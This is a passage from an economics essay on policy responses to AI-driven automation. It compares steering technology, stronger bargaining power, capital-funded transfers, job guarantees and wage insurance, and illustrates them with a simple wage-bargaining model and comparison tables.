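Alberto Garzón defended Acemoglu in the left-wing magazine *Jacobin*. His article, *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), suggests that *The Economist* really attacked Acemoglu because he wants to strengthen the working class. This is a guess about motives, and it doesn't answer the complaint that Acemoglu's approach is unspecific. The caption under the article's main photograph even calls his proposals "all too vague". *Jacobin*, *The Economist* and Smith more or less agree that the proposals are vague, and the paper's three pages on policy give them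 good reason to.

Garzón relates the dispute to an earlier change of mind by the economist David Ricardo. Ricardo at first shared the common view that workers displaced by machines would find new jobs, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main work accepting that machinery often harms workers. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change to what he learned about the cotton industry as a member of Parliament. According to Garzón, Acemoglu concludes that society needs organizations that can push back, as they did in the 19th century.

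This history is better evidence for strengthening workers' organizations than for steering technology, because workers eventually gained unions and the vote, but nobody redesigned the power loom to make weavers more valuable.

### Bargaining power instead of technology

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that the main issue is power. They blame slow wage growth on deliberate policy decisions that let unions decline and the federal minimum wage lose value. They argue that technology had little to do with it and is too often brought up as a distraction. The best AI policy for workers, in this view, would be to improve their bargaining position.

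Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains about half of the rise in wage inequality between groups of workers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that technology had "little to do with it". Their estimates depend on a model and leave plenty of room for other causes. But they also show that workers with similar bargaining institutions fared very differently depending on how many of their tasks machines took over.

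A standard model of bargaining helps show how the two views fit together. Let *y* be the value of what a worker produces, *a* what she could earn elsewhere, and *β* the share of the difference that she can bargain for. Her wage is then

*w* = *a* + *β*(*y* − *a*).

Suppose a worker produces 40 and could earn 20 elsewhere. A new tool raises her output to 50. If other employers need people who can use it, the tool also raises what she could earn elsewhere, to 30.

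| | Weak bargaining position (*β* = 0.2) | Strong bargaining position (*β* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 24 | 30 |
| Tool, but no outside demand for her expertise | 26 | 35 |
| Tool and outside demand for her expertise | 34 | 40 |

Bivens and Zipperer want to raise *β*, while Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson mostly want to raise *a*, by keeping expertise scarce and widely needed. A worker with little bargaining power gains almost nothing from a tool that only her employer values. But if several employers compete for her, she does better with the tool and weak bargaining power than with strong bargaining power and no tool.

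Technology also limits how much workers can gain by bargaining. If a machine could do a worker's job for 28, her employer would keep her at a wage of 24 but replace her at 30. By lowering wages, the decline of unions may have slowed some automation. Stronger bargaining rights would protect pay better if they covered the introduction of machines as well as wages.

### Sharing the proceeds

If automation makes a country richer, the government could let it proceed and redistribute the gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a version of this in 2021. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land. Both taxes would go into a fund that pays every adult citizen. Altman estimated that after a decade of growth each adult might receive about $13,500 a year.

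Transfers on this scale would be large but conceivable. Labor's share of national income fell by 6 percentage points between 1981 and 2016. To return that income to workers, the government would have to take an eighth of the 48 percent that goes to capital, and more if any were wasted.

A large US experiment that Altman helped pay for offers some evidence on how much transfers waste. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. In the first published results, from 2024, their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower than a comparison group's. That loss is an eighth of what they received, and part of it reflects extra free time, which they presumably valued. In the earlier example of two technologies, redistribution was better than steering unless more than 37.5 percent of every transfer disappeared. The experiment doesn't measure the damage from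 the taxes needed to fund transfers, which could be larger, but the loss it did measure is well below that threshold.

Acemoglu and Johnson reject a universal basic income in *Power and Progress*, partly because it accepts a future in which a small elite supports everyone else. People who live on transfers depend on the next legislature to continue them, and they can't apply pressure by striking or leaving, as workers can when employers need them. But expertise is not very secure either, since a new AI model can make it worthless without any change in the law. Transfers can also help people who gain little from pro-worker technology, such as retirees and those who can't work.

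Money may not replace what people get from working, which is one reason to look at other remedies. A reply to an earlier essay by Acemoglu in Boston Review argues that if work really gives people meaning, everyone who can and wants to work should have a job, and that tinkering with taxes and regulation may not achieve this. The state, which already runs many services that are hard to automate, might then have to guarantee employment. A job guarantee would protect people's work, but it wouldn't necessarily make their expertise scarce or well paid.

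### Where the sides part, and what they could combine

Most people in this debate accept that people make choices about technology and that automation can hurt some workers. They disagree more about how much officials can know, what governments can do competently, and whether governments need to protect people's earnings from work or only their overall incomes.

| Remedy | What officials would have to know | What it mainly protects |
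|---|---|---|
| Buying or subsidizing pro-worker tools | how particular tools affect workers | pay from expertise |
| Taxing labor and machines more equally | very little about particular tools | employment and pay |
| Stronger bargaining rights | who represents which workers | pay and conditions of workers who can organize |
| Wage insurance | what displaced workers earned before and after | part of their lost income |
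| Taxes on capital and general transfers | people's income and wealth | everyone's income |

Smith's objection applies most strongly to the first remedy in the table. The others need much less foresight, but they still need a capable government. For example, tax offices measure income every year, although owners of capital can move their capital abroad or understate its value.

The last column involves a value judgment that evidence can't settle. Someone who mainly cares about living standards should choose whichever remedy gets the most money to people at the least cost. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also care about whether people are needed, and would accept a somewhat smaller economy for that. The choice also depends on forecasts, because transfers become more important as machines take over more of the essential work.

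Some policies conflict with each other. If the government paid for transfers with a payroll tax, it would encourage the automation that steering is meant to discourage. A tax on capital income would avoid this problem. Combining stronger bargaining rights with tax breaks for machines would also encourage automation, because workers would become more expensive and replacing them would become cheaper.

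In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) argues that governments can start acting without knowing which future will arrive. He divides the debate into camps, placing Acemoglu among the "patient" and Autor, with an asterisk, among the "excited". For all the futures these camps expect, he recommends better data, more practical training and trials of wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Grants for field trials of AI tools would fit the same approach. They are cheap and would provide the evidence that Gans and Smith say is missing.

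Acemoglu and Autor discussed wage insurance with the television host Jon Stewart in April 2026 (The Singju Post, 2026), but it isn't among the essay's nine proposals. Until 2022, the United States had a small wage insurance program for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the program probably paid for itself.

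A similar wage insurance program could cover people who lose their jobs to AI, although officials would find it hard to prove that AI was the cause. Covering everyone who loses a job would be simpler. But wage insurance pays only people who find another job, so it would not help an expert whom no employer needs anymore.
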